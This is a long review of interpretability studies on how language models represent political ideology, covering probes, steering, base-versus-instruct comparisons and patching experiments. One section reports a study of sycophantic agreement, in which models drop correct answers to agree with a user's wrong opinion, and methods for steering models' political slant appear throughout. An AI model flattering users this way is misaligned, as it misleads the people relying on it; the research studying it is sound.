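The politicians' scores come from DW-NOMINATE, a method that grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the 1980s. It places every member of the US Congress in a two-dimensional space, at the positions that best reproduce how the members voted. Members who usually vote together end up close together. "DW" stands for "dynamic weighted". The method allows a member's position to change steadily over a career, which puts scores from different Congresses on a common scale.

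The probing studies use the first dimension, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In a talk on their paper, Kim and colleagues cited an estimate that this dimension alone explains 83% of the variation in congressional votes.

Such a score is only a proxy when the question is about one measure. The method uses the record of who voted which way and ignores what the bills say. Two senators could both score +0.2 even if one votes for a higher minimum wage because most employers in their state already pay it, and the other votes against it because of the cost to small businesses. The calculation doesn't include their reasons. A head that predicts the score could therefore help a model guess which side a politician is on without helping it weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

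### Three models and 552 politicians

Kim and colleagues studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They asked each model for statements by 552 politicians, who were the President and everyone who served in the House or Senate during the 116th Congress (2019–2021). Each prompt named one politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They fitted the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

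They measured accuracy with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table also includes two tests explained below.

| Correlation | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single head, politicians | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best 32 heads averaged, politicians | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same 32 heads, news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
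| Steering strength and slant of essays | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

The most predictive heads were mainly in the middle layers. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the top heads included two in layer 15, one in layer 16 and one in layer 18.

Several checks suggest these probes found more than noise. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, which is roughly what the best of 1,024 heads would reach by chance. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference (0.855 for the best head in Llama 2). When the researchers tried to predict the cube of the scores, which keeps the politicians in the same order but changes the distances between them, the share of variance the probes explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. The activations therefore seem to reflect the distances between politicians as well as their order.

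Party membership probably accounts for much of the 0.87 correlation. If two parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap, which is nearly true in Congress, a probe that put everyone in the right party but ordered the members of each party at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.87, it would also need a correlation of about 0.5 within each party. The probes seem to recover differences within parties, but less accurately than 0.87 suggests.

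A probe could also do well if the model had memorised published DW-NOMINATE scores along with the names. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts about 400 news outlets. They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels score individual articles. The correlations were 0.72 to 0.80, which is hard to explain by memorised congressional scores. The predictions could still reflect each outlet's reputation, since the prompt contained little besides the outlet's name.

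They then let the models write essays on policy issues and applied the probes to each word. When Mistral described the case for immigration, the probe on one head gave liberal scores, and when it went on to the problems immigration can cause, the scores became conservative. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the scores depend on the view the text is describing at that moment, which isn't necessarily the view the model would give if it had to choose. If a user writes "I support a higher minimum wage" before the minimum-wage question, a liberal score might reflect only that sentence.

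### Steering with the same probes

Kim and colleagues also used the probes to change what the models wrote. At each new token, they added a multiple of θ to the outputs of the 16 to 96 most predictive heads, scaled by how much each head's activations normally vary. They generated 1,134 essays, one for each combination of nine issues, seven multiples of θ, six head counts and three models. GPT-4o rated the essays' political slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of essays, its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

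Steering towards the conservative end made the essays more conservative in all three models, most clearly in Llama 2. The effect was strongest for immigration and abortion and weakest for free speech and trust in science. Steering also worked on events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended. Given a neutral description of the 2023 US car workers' strike, the model defended workers' rights when steered left and called the strike unnecessary when steered right.

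So activity along these directions can affect what a model writes. The experiment doesn't measure how much the directions contributed to the essays the models wrote without steering. It also can't isolate the effect of any one head, because it always changed at least 16 together. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) examined whether the directions also affect decisions, using other tasks.

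### European politicians and names spelled backwards

In their talk, Kim and colleagues reported that the probes predicted political perspectives in other countries only modestly well. Nourji (2026) examined this more closely in a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, by fitting new probes to 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004. The members' scores came from political scientists who had applied the NOMINATE method to votes in that parliament. The prompts followed the American ones, with "the European Parliament" in place of "the United States".

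Nourji also ran a control that kept the American politicians' names but replaced the political task with an instruction to reverse the characters of the name and output nothing else. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US, 1999–2005 (three Congresses) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
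| US, reversing the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The name-reversal results are the clearest evidence in these studies that a model can hold political information its task doesn't require. Spelling a senator's name backwards doesn't depend on how conservative the senator is, yet the best head in Llama 2 still predicted ideology with a correlation of 0.77, about what party membership alone would give. In all three models, the probes predicted American ideology during this spelling exercise better than they predicted European ideology during a political task.

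American politicians from the same years gave correlations of at least 0.80, so the age of the European data doesn't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English-language training text, and that their left-right divide may not match the American one. The study can't separate these explanations.

Nourji also compared which heads were predictive on the American and European prompts by correlating the heads' accuracies on the two sets. The correlation was 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen. Accuracies for different American Congresses correlated at 0.95 to 0.99. Accuracies on the political prompts and the name-reversal prompts correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62, and after Nourji shuffled the scores, correlations stayed below 0.25.

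Nourji concludes that the models represent American and European ideology in partly the same heads, but leaves open whether those heads affect the models' output. The correlation between the two lists of heads may overstate the overlap. If early heads predict badly and middle heads predict well for both parliaments, the lists will correlate even if different heads stand out within each layer. The comparison also covers only how well the heads predict, so the American and European probes on one head could point in different directions. Nourji says that analyses controlling for party and country are among the checks still needed.

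### Party from a single tweet

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress instead of prompts that name a politician. It applied a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict the author's party from the text of a single tweet. The probes read the whole residual stream, so they can show at which layers the information is available but not which heads or neurons put it there.

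Tam measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32, and then rose slowly to 0.945. This depth roughly matches that of the middle-layer heads Kim and colleagues found. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which prompted models to adopt a liberal or conservative persona, likewise found that representations matching the persona formed only past the model's midpoint.

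When Tam asked the model for the author's party, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. At layer 18, the probe's average scores for the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. Tam takes the gap between the probe's performance and the model's answers as a sign that the model uses partisan information implicitly, in its framing and tone. But the probe was trained on a very large set of labelled tweets and may have picked up habits of wording that the model never connects with a party. The results could equally mean that the model doesn't use much of what the probe finds.

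The study uses text from members of Congress, not users, so it doesn't directly test its claim that the model infers a user's partisan identity and adapts its answers to it. Members of Congress write unusually partisan text, often about each other, and an ordinary person asking about the minimum wage may give far weaker signals. A direct test would compare the model's answers to the same question in conversations with people whose politics are known.

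To test whether the direction can influence the text, Tam amplified or removed it at layer 18 on 150 prompts. One prompt began "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When pushed left, the model cited the Economic Policy Institute on higher earnings for about 41 million workers. When pushed right, it cited the Cato Institute on a cost of about $1,200 a year for the average family. With the direction removed, it mentioned both gains for low-paid workers and possible job losses.

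Results on other prompts were less consistent. On repealing Obamacare, the model's text opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it, and only the cited sources changed. When Tam removed the direction, the completion about Medicare for All was recognisably conservative. The direction can evidently change political text, but adjusting it doesn't shift the model's position predictably.

### The same model before and after alignment training

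Llama 3.1 8B has a base version, trained only to continue text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) ran both versions on 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured their layer-18 activations along the partisan direction from the tweet study.

| | Base | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
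| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model's output often favoured one side. It continued a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's own voice. It also called abortion access a right. The Instruct model's output described the positions of others or set out several perspectives, which fits that model's narrower range of scores. But Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions, because the direction came from the Instruct model.

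The Instruct model's own scores are also puzzling. They average 0.169, more than twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080), although Tam judged the model's answers neutral. Tam looked for the source with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an activation into a constant and a small number of features. The constant supplied 0.114 of the 0.169. Tam attributes it to the average position of the tweets that trained the autoencoder. This is hard to reconcile with the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, because any mixture of them must lie between those values, and 0.114 is higher than both. The constant is learned, so it may not equal the average of the tweets.

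The features added another 0.041 in total, most of it from a single feature. The tweets that activated it most strongly had numbered points, statistics and formal citations, and in this collection such tweets came mostly from Republicans. The Instruct model tends to answer in numbered lists. A probe trained on one kind of text can therefore score another kind as "Republican" because of its layout.

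Tam also identified five features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. They were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. Artificially activating two of them made the base model's text more partisan but left the Instruct model's text balanced. The probe's score moved by the same amount in both models, because the change in score is determined by the angle between the added vector and the probe's direction. A shift in a probe's score after steering is therefore not evidence that the model's answer has changed.

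Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between partisan information and the model's text. The two studies better support the claim that training weakened it, since amplifying the whole partisan direction changed the Instruct model's text in the earlier study. Also, the neutral answers came from prompts that let the model present both sides. Tam suggests that other studies may have found left-leaning results because their questions force a choice, for example with "Answer Yes or No". Under that instruction, even a model that would otherwise write a balanced paragraph about the minimum wage has to favor one of the two words.

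### Four dimensions instead of one

A single left-right scale combines issues that don't always go together. Someone can favour a higher minimum wage and strict policing. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided the scale into four:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
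| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

One study used GPT-4o to write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, about 10,000 statements in all. The researchers then looked for directions in the activations of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, that separate the left-leaning statements from the right-leaning ones. They tried a linear probe, the difference between the average left and right activations, and the main direction of variation among the differences between paired statements.

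On new statements from the same collection, the linear probe was right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 92% for the difference of averages, and from 50% (chance) to 84% for the main direction of variation. These figures use the best layer for each dimension, so they are somewhat optimistic. All three methods were used to find the same concept in the same activations, so a poor result from one is weak evidence that the information is missing. The results on Tam's tweets were similar. At layer 18, the difference between the parties' averages reached an AUC of only 0.715, far below the trained probe.

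The case for separate dimensions rests partly on an overlap in Llama 3 8B. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues credit their method with separating the two concepts, but they used the same method and the same four dimensions at both layers, so the change seems to come from measuring at a different layer.

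Their test on other material is more convincing. It used statements based on a political questionnaire and a media-bias quiz. A probe trained on one left-right axis had done reasonably well on the original collection but was less accurate on these statements, while the separate probes stayed accurate. An economic probe therefore seems a better choice than a general one for the minimum-wage question. It would still detect which side a statement takes. Because GPT-4o wrote the training statements from keywords such as "equality" and "market", a probe could learn those words and miss an argument that avoids them.

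Hu and colleagues also found a case in which the most likely words in the model's middle layers differed from its output. They gave Mistral 7B the statement that the rich should pay more tax to support the poor, steered the model politically to the right, and read off the most likely next words at every layer. In the middle layers, these words became negative. In the last two layers, they were replaced by "subject", apparently the start of an answer that the question is subjective. A probe in the middle layers would have missed this change.

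### Neurons with ethical descriptions

The studies above looked for directions in heads or layers. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined individual neurons while the model answered 54 moral prompts. Seven were policy questions, including whether taxes on the wealthy should be higher, lower or the same. Most of the rest were versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five others by causing one death.

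They used software from Transluce, a research organisation that has generated a short description of every neuron in this model. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "fairness" or "harm", but excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used the word in another sense. For each prompt, they ranked tens of thousands of neurons by their highest activation, divided by an extreme value for the same neuron to put all neurons on a common scale.

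About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related for every type of prompt, but their position in the ranking varied more. The first ethics-related neuron typically came 3rd in the two main groups of trolley prompts. Among the policy questions, it came 2nd for America's role in the world, 6th for social welfare, 8th for immigration, 9th for abortion, 11th for gun control, 42nd for taxes and 43rd for healthcare.

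The differences between policy questions in the rank of the first ethics label may be due to chance, so they don't establish that the model treats taxes as a technical matter and foreign policy as a moral one. If the ethics labels were placed in the list at random, the first would come at position 19 on average, with a spread wide enough that ranks of 2 and 42 would both be unremarkable. The average over the seven policy questions is 17.

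The trolley result is stronger, since a random order would usually put the first label around position 13. But it depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. When Dasdan and colleagues removed the label from that neuron alone, the typical position moved from third in both groups to sixth in one and seventh in the other. Two runs of practically the same trolley prompt gave positions 4 and 2, which indicates how much the ranking can vary when the question is essentially the same.

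Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things that an audit could measure: how common ethics-related neurons are, how high they rank, what the model answers, and whether the neurons cause the answer. They measured the first three. On the 31 trolley prompts in those two groups, the model recommended intervening 19 times, recommended against it once and gave no definite recommendation 11 times. These answers came from different runs than the neuron rankings, so individual answers can't be matched to rankings. The ranking also uses each neuron's peak activation across the prompt and response together, so it doesn't show whether a neuron peaked while the model was deciding or only when it wrote the word "ethical" in an explanation afterwards.

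Experiments that change the neurons and record the verdict are still needed to show whether the neurons affect the answers. Without them, a 5% share doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part in the answers, and a high rank doesn't mean that a neuron influences them. For example, on the minimum wage, a neuron whose description mentions only employment statistics could represent the concern about lost jobs that leads the model to answer No.

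## Experiments that alter components and record the policy answer

To test whether a neuron or head affects a policy answer, researchers change it and let the model answer again. The conclusion they can draw depends on how they change it:

| Intervention | Change to the component | Conclusion if the answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | Its activation becomes zero or an average | The answer depends on the component |
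| Patching | Its activation comes from the "lower" prompt | The component carries a difference between the prompts that matters to the answer |
| Steering | The researcher adds a chosen vector to its output | The answer is sensitive to that vector at that point in the model |

### Necessity and sufficiency

As in the study by Yao and colleagues, ablation measures a component's necessity and patching measures its sufficiency. In the content pair, the "raise" prompt scores +2.4 and the "lower" prompt scores −1.6. If ablating a group of heads reduces the "raise" score to +1.8, the group's necessity is 0.6 / 2.4 = 25%. If replacing the same heads' outputs with those from the "lower" prompt reduces the score to −0.6, the group's sufficiency is 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%. Both results can be true of the same heads if other heads also carry the word "raise", because those other heads maintain the answer when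 the group is ablated but can't outweigh the group when it carries "lower".

Ablating a head can also have a large effect when patching it has none. For example, ablating a head that passes on the instruction "Answer Yes or No" might remove most of the score, but patching it from the "lower" prompt would change nothing, because both prompts contain the same instruction.

Many studies of political answers record only whether the answer flips, which is a cruder measure than the score. An intervention that lowers the score from +2.4 to +0.2 removes over 90% of the model's preference for Yes, but the answer is still Yes. Lowering another question's score from +0.1 to −0.1 flips the answer, even though the change is much smaller. The flip rate therefore depends on how strongly the model preferred its original answers, as well as on the component.

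### Neurons that change with political fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about race can also move its answers about the economy to the right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that cause this spillover in two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a method they call Political Neuron Localization through Activation Contrasting (PNLAC).

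They used a collection of about 6,000 political questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on the left-leaning responses and another on the right-leaning ones. Both copies then processed the same text, and each neuron received a score:

score = √(average of [activation in right copy − activation in left copy]²)

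where the average runs over the tokens of the responses. Because of the square, the score measures how much the two copies differ and ignores the direction. A neuron that is 0.3 higher in the right copy on half of the tokens and 0.3 lower on the other half scores 0.3, the same as one that is always 0.3 higher.

For each of the six topics, the researchers listed the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They called a neuron "general" if it was on all six lists and "topic-specific" if it was on only some of them. General neurons made up about 4.35% of each model's neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, or roughly 20,000 and 3,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 2025 version of the paper places most of them in the topmost layers, while the version Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 places them in the middle and later layers.

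These percentages imply that about 87% of each topic's list was the same for all six topics. A shared political mechanism would produce this overlap, but so would neurons that change a lot under any fine-tuning. The score doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so neurons with large activations are more likely to appear on every list. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on, say, formal and casual answers about cooking would show how many of the 20,000 neurons are specific to politics.

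The researchers then patched the selected neurons, replacing their activations with those from a right-leaning copy of the model while the original model wrote its responses. The original leaned left on nearly every topic. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as left- or right-leaning. Patching the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic clearly moved the stance on that topic and moved the others a little. The researchers found the same pattern in the other three models and on statements from two political questionnaires.

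This is good evidence that the selected neurons are sufficient to transfer much of what fine-tuning changed, but weaker evidence about how the original model reached its left-leaning answers. The patch copies the activations that differ most between a left-leaning and a right-leaning model, so some movement to the right is almost guaranteed. The prompts also included an instruction to write from "a leaning perspective", which a person asking about the minimum wage wouldn't include.

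The last experiment, InhibitFT, did not switch any neurons off, despite its name. The researchers fine-tuned the model on right-leaning answers again but prevented training from changing the output weights of the general neurons. They then measured how far the model's stance had spread to topics outside the training data, on a scale where −1 is fully left and +1 fully right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error measure (lower means less spillover) was:

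| Fine-tuning topic | Normal fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model, which appears to be the difference between the two averages, 0.63 and 0.42. Relative to normal fine-tuning, the reduction is about a third, ranging from half for crime to 8% for science. Freezing random neurons didn't help on any topic, so the choice of neurons matters. But the result is about where training stores a new political leaning, and a neuron could be important for that while contributing little to the answer the model gave before training.

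### Heads that carry the user's opinion

The experiment closest to the deference pair uses factual questions. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

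The experiments compared three prompts. In one example, the correct answer is (D), Helium. The plain prompt contains only the question and the options. In the second prompt, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is Hydrogen, and the model agrees. The third prompt has no opinion, but Helium and Hydrogen have swapped letters, so the correct answer is now (B). The model's answer changes from D to B with both the second and third prompts, first because of the user's opinion and then because it correctly follows the new labels. A head that matters only when the user gives an opinion is probably processing that opinion, and one that matters for both changes is probably involved in choosing a letter.

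The researchers patched activations from the plain prompt into each of the other two and measured how much of the original answer came back:

restoration = (patched − changed) / (plain − changed)

where each term is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one. If this difference is +3 on the plain prompt, −1 with the opinion, and +1 after patching, restoration is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

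The first experiment patched the whole residual stream at the last token. In Llama, patching into the label-swapped prompt had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. Patching into the prompt with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. So the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model selects a letter. In those layers, the stream doesn't favour either letter when projected onto the vocabulary, so direct logit attribution would miss the opinion's arrival.

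The next experiment patched one head at a time. For heads from layer 17 onwards, a head's effect in one comparison strongly predicted its effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). The paper calls these later heads "answer retrieval heads". For earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few of them had a large effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on these "opinion heads" could recover the user's preferred answer but could not recover the correct one with much accuracy.

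Ablating a few opinion heads in Llama removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and hardly reduced accuracy on the plain questions. Chen and colleagues ablated the heads in order of how well ablating each one alone had achieved this, so the order was chosen to produce a good result. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

The heads seem to respond to the opinion itself, not just the letter in it. The researchers repeated the patching with questions without options, with opinions given in a second turn, and with opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. In each variation, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the original test. When the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), the overlap fell to four of ten. Some of the heads in that case encoded the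 model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

"I support a higher minimum wage" resembles the descriptive opinions, since it implies Yes without containing the word, but whether the same heads carry it is untested. A policy version of the experiment would also need a different measure of success, because there is no correct answer to restore. The obvious substitute is to use the model's answer to the question without any stated opinion as a baseline. If ablating the opinion heads returns the score to that baseline after both "I support" and "I oppose", the heads carry the user's view. If ablation moves the score towards Yes in both cases, the heads do something else.

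### The same policy in different grammar

A change in grammar can also move a model's answer. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, started with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites and rewrote them in six ways. Two of the rewrites reverse the meaning and four preserve it. For the minimum wage, they would look like this:

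| Rewrite | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The government should raise the minimum wage. | |
| Negation | The government should not raise the minimum wage. | Reversed |
| Opposite | The government should lower the minimum wage. | Reversed |
| Passive | The minimum wage should be raised by the government. | Preserved |
| It-cleft | It is the minimum wage that the government should raise. | Preserved |
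| Wh-cleft | What the government should raise is the minimum wage. | Preserved |
| Support verb | The government should make an increase to the minimum wage. | Preserved |

The researchers had four models (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Qwen3 4B and 14B) rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and sampled 30 answers per statement. They counted a flip when a model took the wrong side after a rewrite, which for a negation means failing to change sides. They included only pairs in which the model leaned clearly to one side on each version.

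Depending on the rewrite, the flip rate was 3.5% to 27.0% for the smaller Gemma model and 0% to 19.0% for the larger one. It was 0% to 23.0% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0% to 14.3% for the larger one. The rewrites that reverse the meaning caused the most flips and the support verbs the fewest. The larger models look more stable, but they also had a clear lean on fewer statements, and an answer without a clear lean can't flip. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had a clear lean on almost every statement, and the 12-billion-parameter one on little more than half.

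Even the four rewrites that preserve the meaning typically shifted the smaller Gemma model's ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Ratings typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points between two different policy statements, and by 0.2 to 0.4 points between two sampled answers to the same prompt. The policy therefore affects the ratings most, but the grammar affects them more than random sampling does.

To find out where these shifts arise, Huang and colleagues patched activations from the original statement into the run on the rewritten one, always at the last position before the answer. They compared the distributions of ratings by measuring how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one into the other. If the model puts all its probability on 6 for the original statement and on 3 for the rewrite, the distance is 3. If patching moves all the probability for the rewrite to 5, the distance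 falls to 1, so the patch has removed two thirds of the difference.

Patching the full output of a middle or late layer restored the original ratings best. Patching only a layer's attention output or only its MLP output had a much weaker effect, and in the larger models it mostly moved the ratings towards neutral. A layer's full output is the entire residual stream at that position, and after the last layer nothing else affects the answer, so patching there must restore everything. The failure of patching at early layers is more informative, because it indicates that the last position doesn't yet hold the stance at that stage.

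The patching also covers less of the grammar question than the behavioural results do. The two larger models flipped so rarely on the meaning-preserving rewrites that the researchers patched them only on negations and opposites, using pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides. In these models, the experiment therefore traces how a change in meaning reaches the answer, not how grammar alone causes a flip. The researchers add that their patches show where an intervention is sufficient to restore the stance, which may not be where the shift begins.

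### One judgement and several answer formats

A model can also contradict itself when only the answer format changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked if they are similar. They looked for the source of such contradictions in five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Their five tasks include judging grammar, comparing sentences and rating reviews, and none is political.

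For each task, one study traced one circuit for a rating from 1 to 5 and another for a categorical answer such as Yes or No. It scored connections with a form of edge attribution patching that also covers connections between token positions. It calls the components shared by the two circuits the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads analysed were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit, and 5 were only in the Yes/No circuit. Tracing only the Yes/No answer would have identified eight heads without showing that five of them were specific to that format.

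The main test was to take the evaluator's activations from a prompt that produces a high rating and insert them into a categorical prompt whose answer would be negative. If the evaluator holds the judgement and the formatters only express it, the answer should become positive. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it did, for the three tasks that had enough pairs:

| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | Are two sentences similar? | Is a review positive? |
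| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0 | 5.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | – | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 96.8 | 1.1 |

The result is very clear for Qwen2.5-7B and mostly negative for the other four models. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that don't accept a pattern from a different format, particularly when there are three possible answers. They acknowledge that the evaluator's own activations may instead depend on the format in these models. To support their explanation, they cite experiments in which steering the same components along a single direction did change the output. Still, a stable judgement followed by a fragile formatting stage is established for only one of the five models and is a plausible hypothesis for the rest.

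In Llama-3.1-8B, the evaluator consists of eight entire MLP layers (a quarter of all neurons) and no attention heads, so it is also not a small, specialised part of the model. Ablating it lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 76% to 47%. The researchers count this as a sign of specialisation because ablating eight random MLP layers lowered accuracy further, to 22%. But the random layers could come from anywhere outside the evaluator, including the first few layers, which nearly every task presumably needs.

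### When a policy circuit only formats the answer

These results suggest that a search for a policy circuit can mistakenly include heads that affect the answer only because it has to be Yes or No. A researcher who asks the minimum-wage question and scores every head by its effect on Yes minus No might find a small set with high faithfulness that includes such heads.

To tell them apart, the researcher can ablate each head under several conditions. Here are three invented heads that look the same on the original question:

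| Head | Change in Yes minus No on "raise" (+2.4) | Change in Yes minus No on "lower" (−1.6) | Change in stance with A/B labels (+1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Q | −1.0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| R | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

The last column uses the stance averaged over both assignments of the letters, as in the first section. Head P promotes the word Yes regardless of the proposal. Head Q supports Yes on one prompt and No on the other, so it passes the test with the content pair. But it has no effect when the model answers with letters, so it is a formatter that turns a finished decision into Yes or No. Only head R affects the choice in both formats.

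Even R may have nothing to do with policy. The answer retrieval heads that Chen and colleagues found would behave the same way, and those heads work on questions about helium. Running the ablation on non-political questions such as "Is Paris in France?" would help identify such heads. A head that matters for the minimum wage and the fuel tax in every format, but not for Paris, is a much better candidate for a policy component than one that only scores high on a single prompt.

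Wording needs the same check. If a head's effect disappears when "The government should raise the minimum wage" becomes "What the government should raise is the minimum wage", the head probably depends on the position of a word in the sentence. Rewording can also change the model's answer, so the comparison works best on questions where the answer stays the same.

### Steering with irrelevant concepts

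Steering experiments have a similar problem. If adding a "fairness" vector changes a model's answer from No to Yes, that may not show that fairness plays a part in the model's decision. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this inference. It gave a model synthetic policymaking scenarios and added vectors at selected layers, first for concepts ethically relevant to policy and then, as a control, for irrelevant themes.

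Irrelevant concepts flipped the decisions at least as often as relevant ones. How the scenario framed the policy affected the flip rate more than the category of the concept did. The audit also found that decisions form mostly in later layers, consistent with the layer at which Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin.

An irrelevant vector can flip an answer if it is long enough. As in attribution patching, adding a vector changes the logit difference by roughly the inner product of that vector and the gradient. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has 1/64 of the effect of a vector of the same length that points along the gradient (64 is the square root of 4,096), but steering vectors can be long. Suppose that adding random vectors of a given length produces normally distributed changes in the score, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then about 21% of them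 would flip a score of +2.4 to No, and 49% would flip a score of +0.1. If the framing of a scenario affects how firm the initial decision is, this alone could make framing matter more than the concept.

A flipped answer therefore shows only that the answer is sensitive to a disturbance of that size in that place, not that the vector or the component that received it carries policy content. To support a stronger claim, the fairness vector has to flip answers more often than irrelevant vectors of the same length, and in a direction that fits the concept. For example, it should make the model more favourable to proposals the model describes as fair and less favourable to those it describes as unfair.

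Steering vectors may also not encode the concepts they are named for. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla built steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT with four methods and split them into sparse features. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be among its strongest. The matching feature was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This could be partly because sparse features only approximate what the model represents. Still, a vector's effect on the output is not enough to establish its meaning.

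### One ideological direction in three tasks

If a left-right direction had a fixed meaning in a model, steering along it should have consistent effects on different political tasks. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang) tested this with the directions that Kim and colleagues had used to predict politicians' voting records from attention heads. Zhang steered 8 to 96 heads at a time in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

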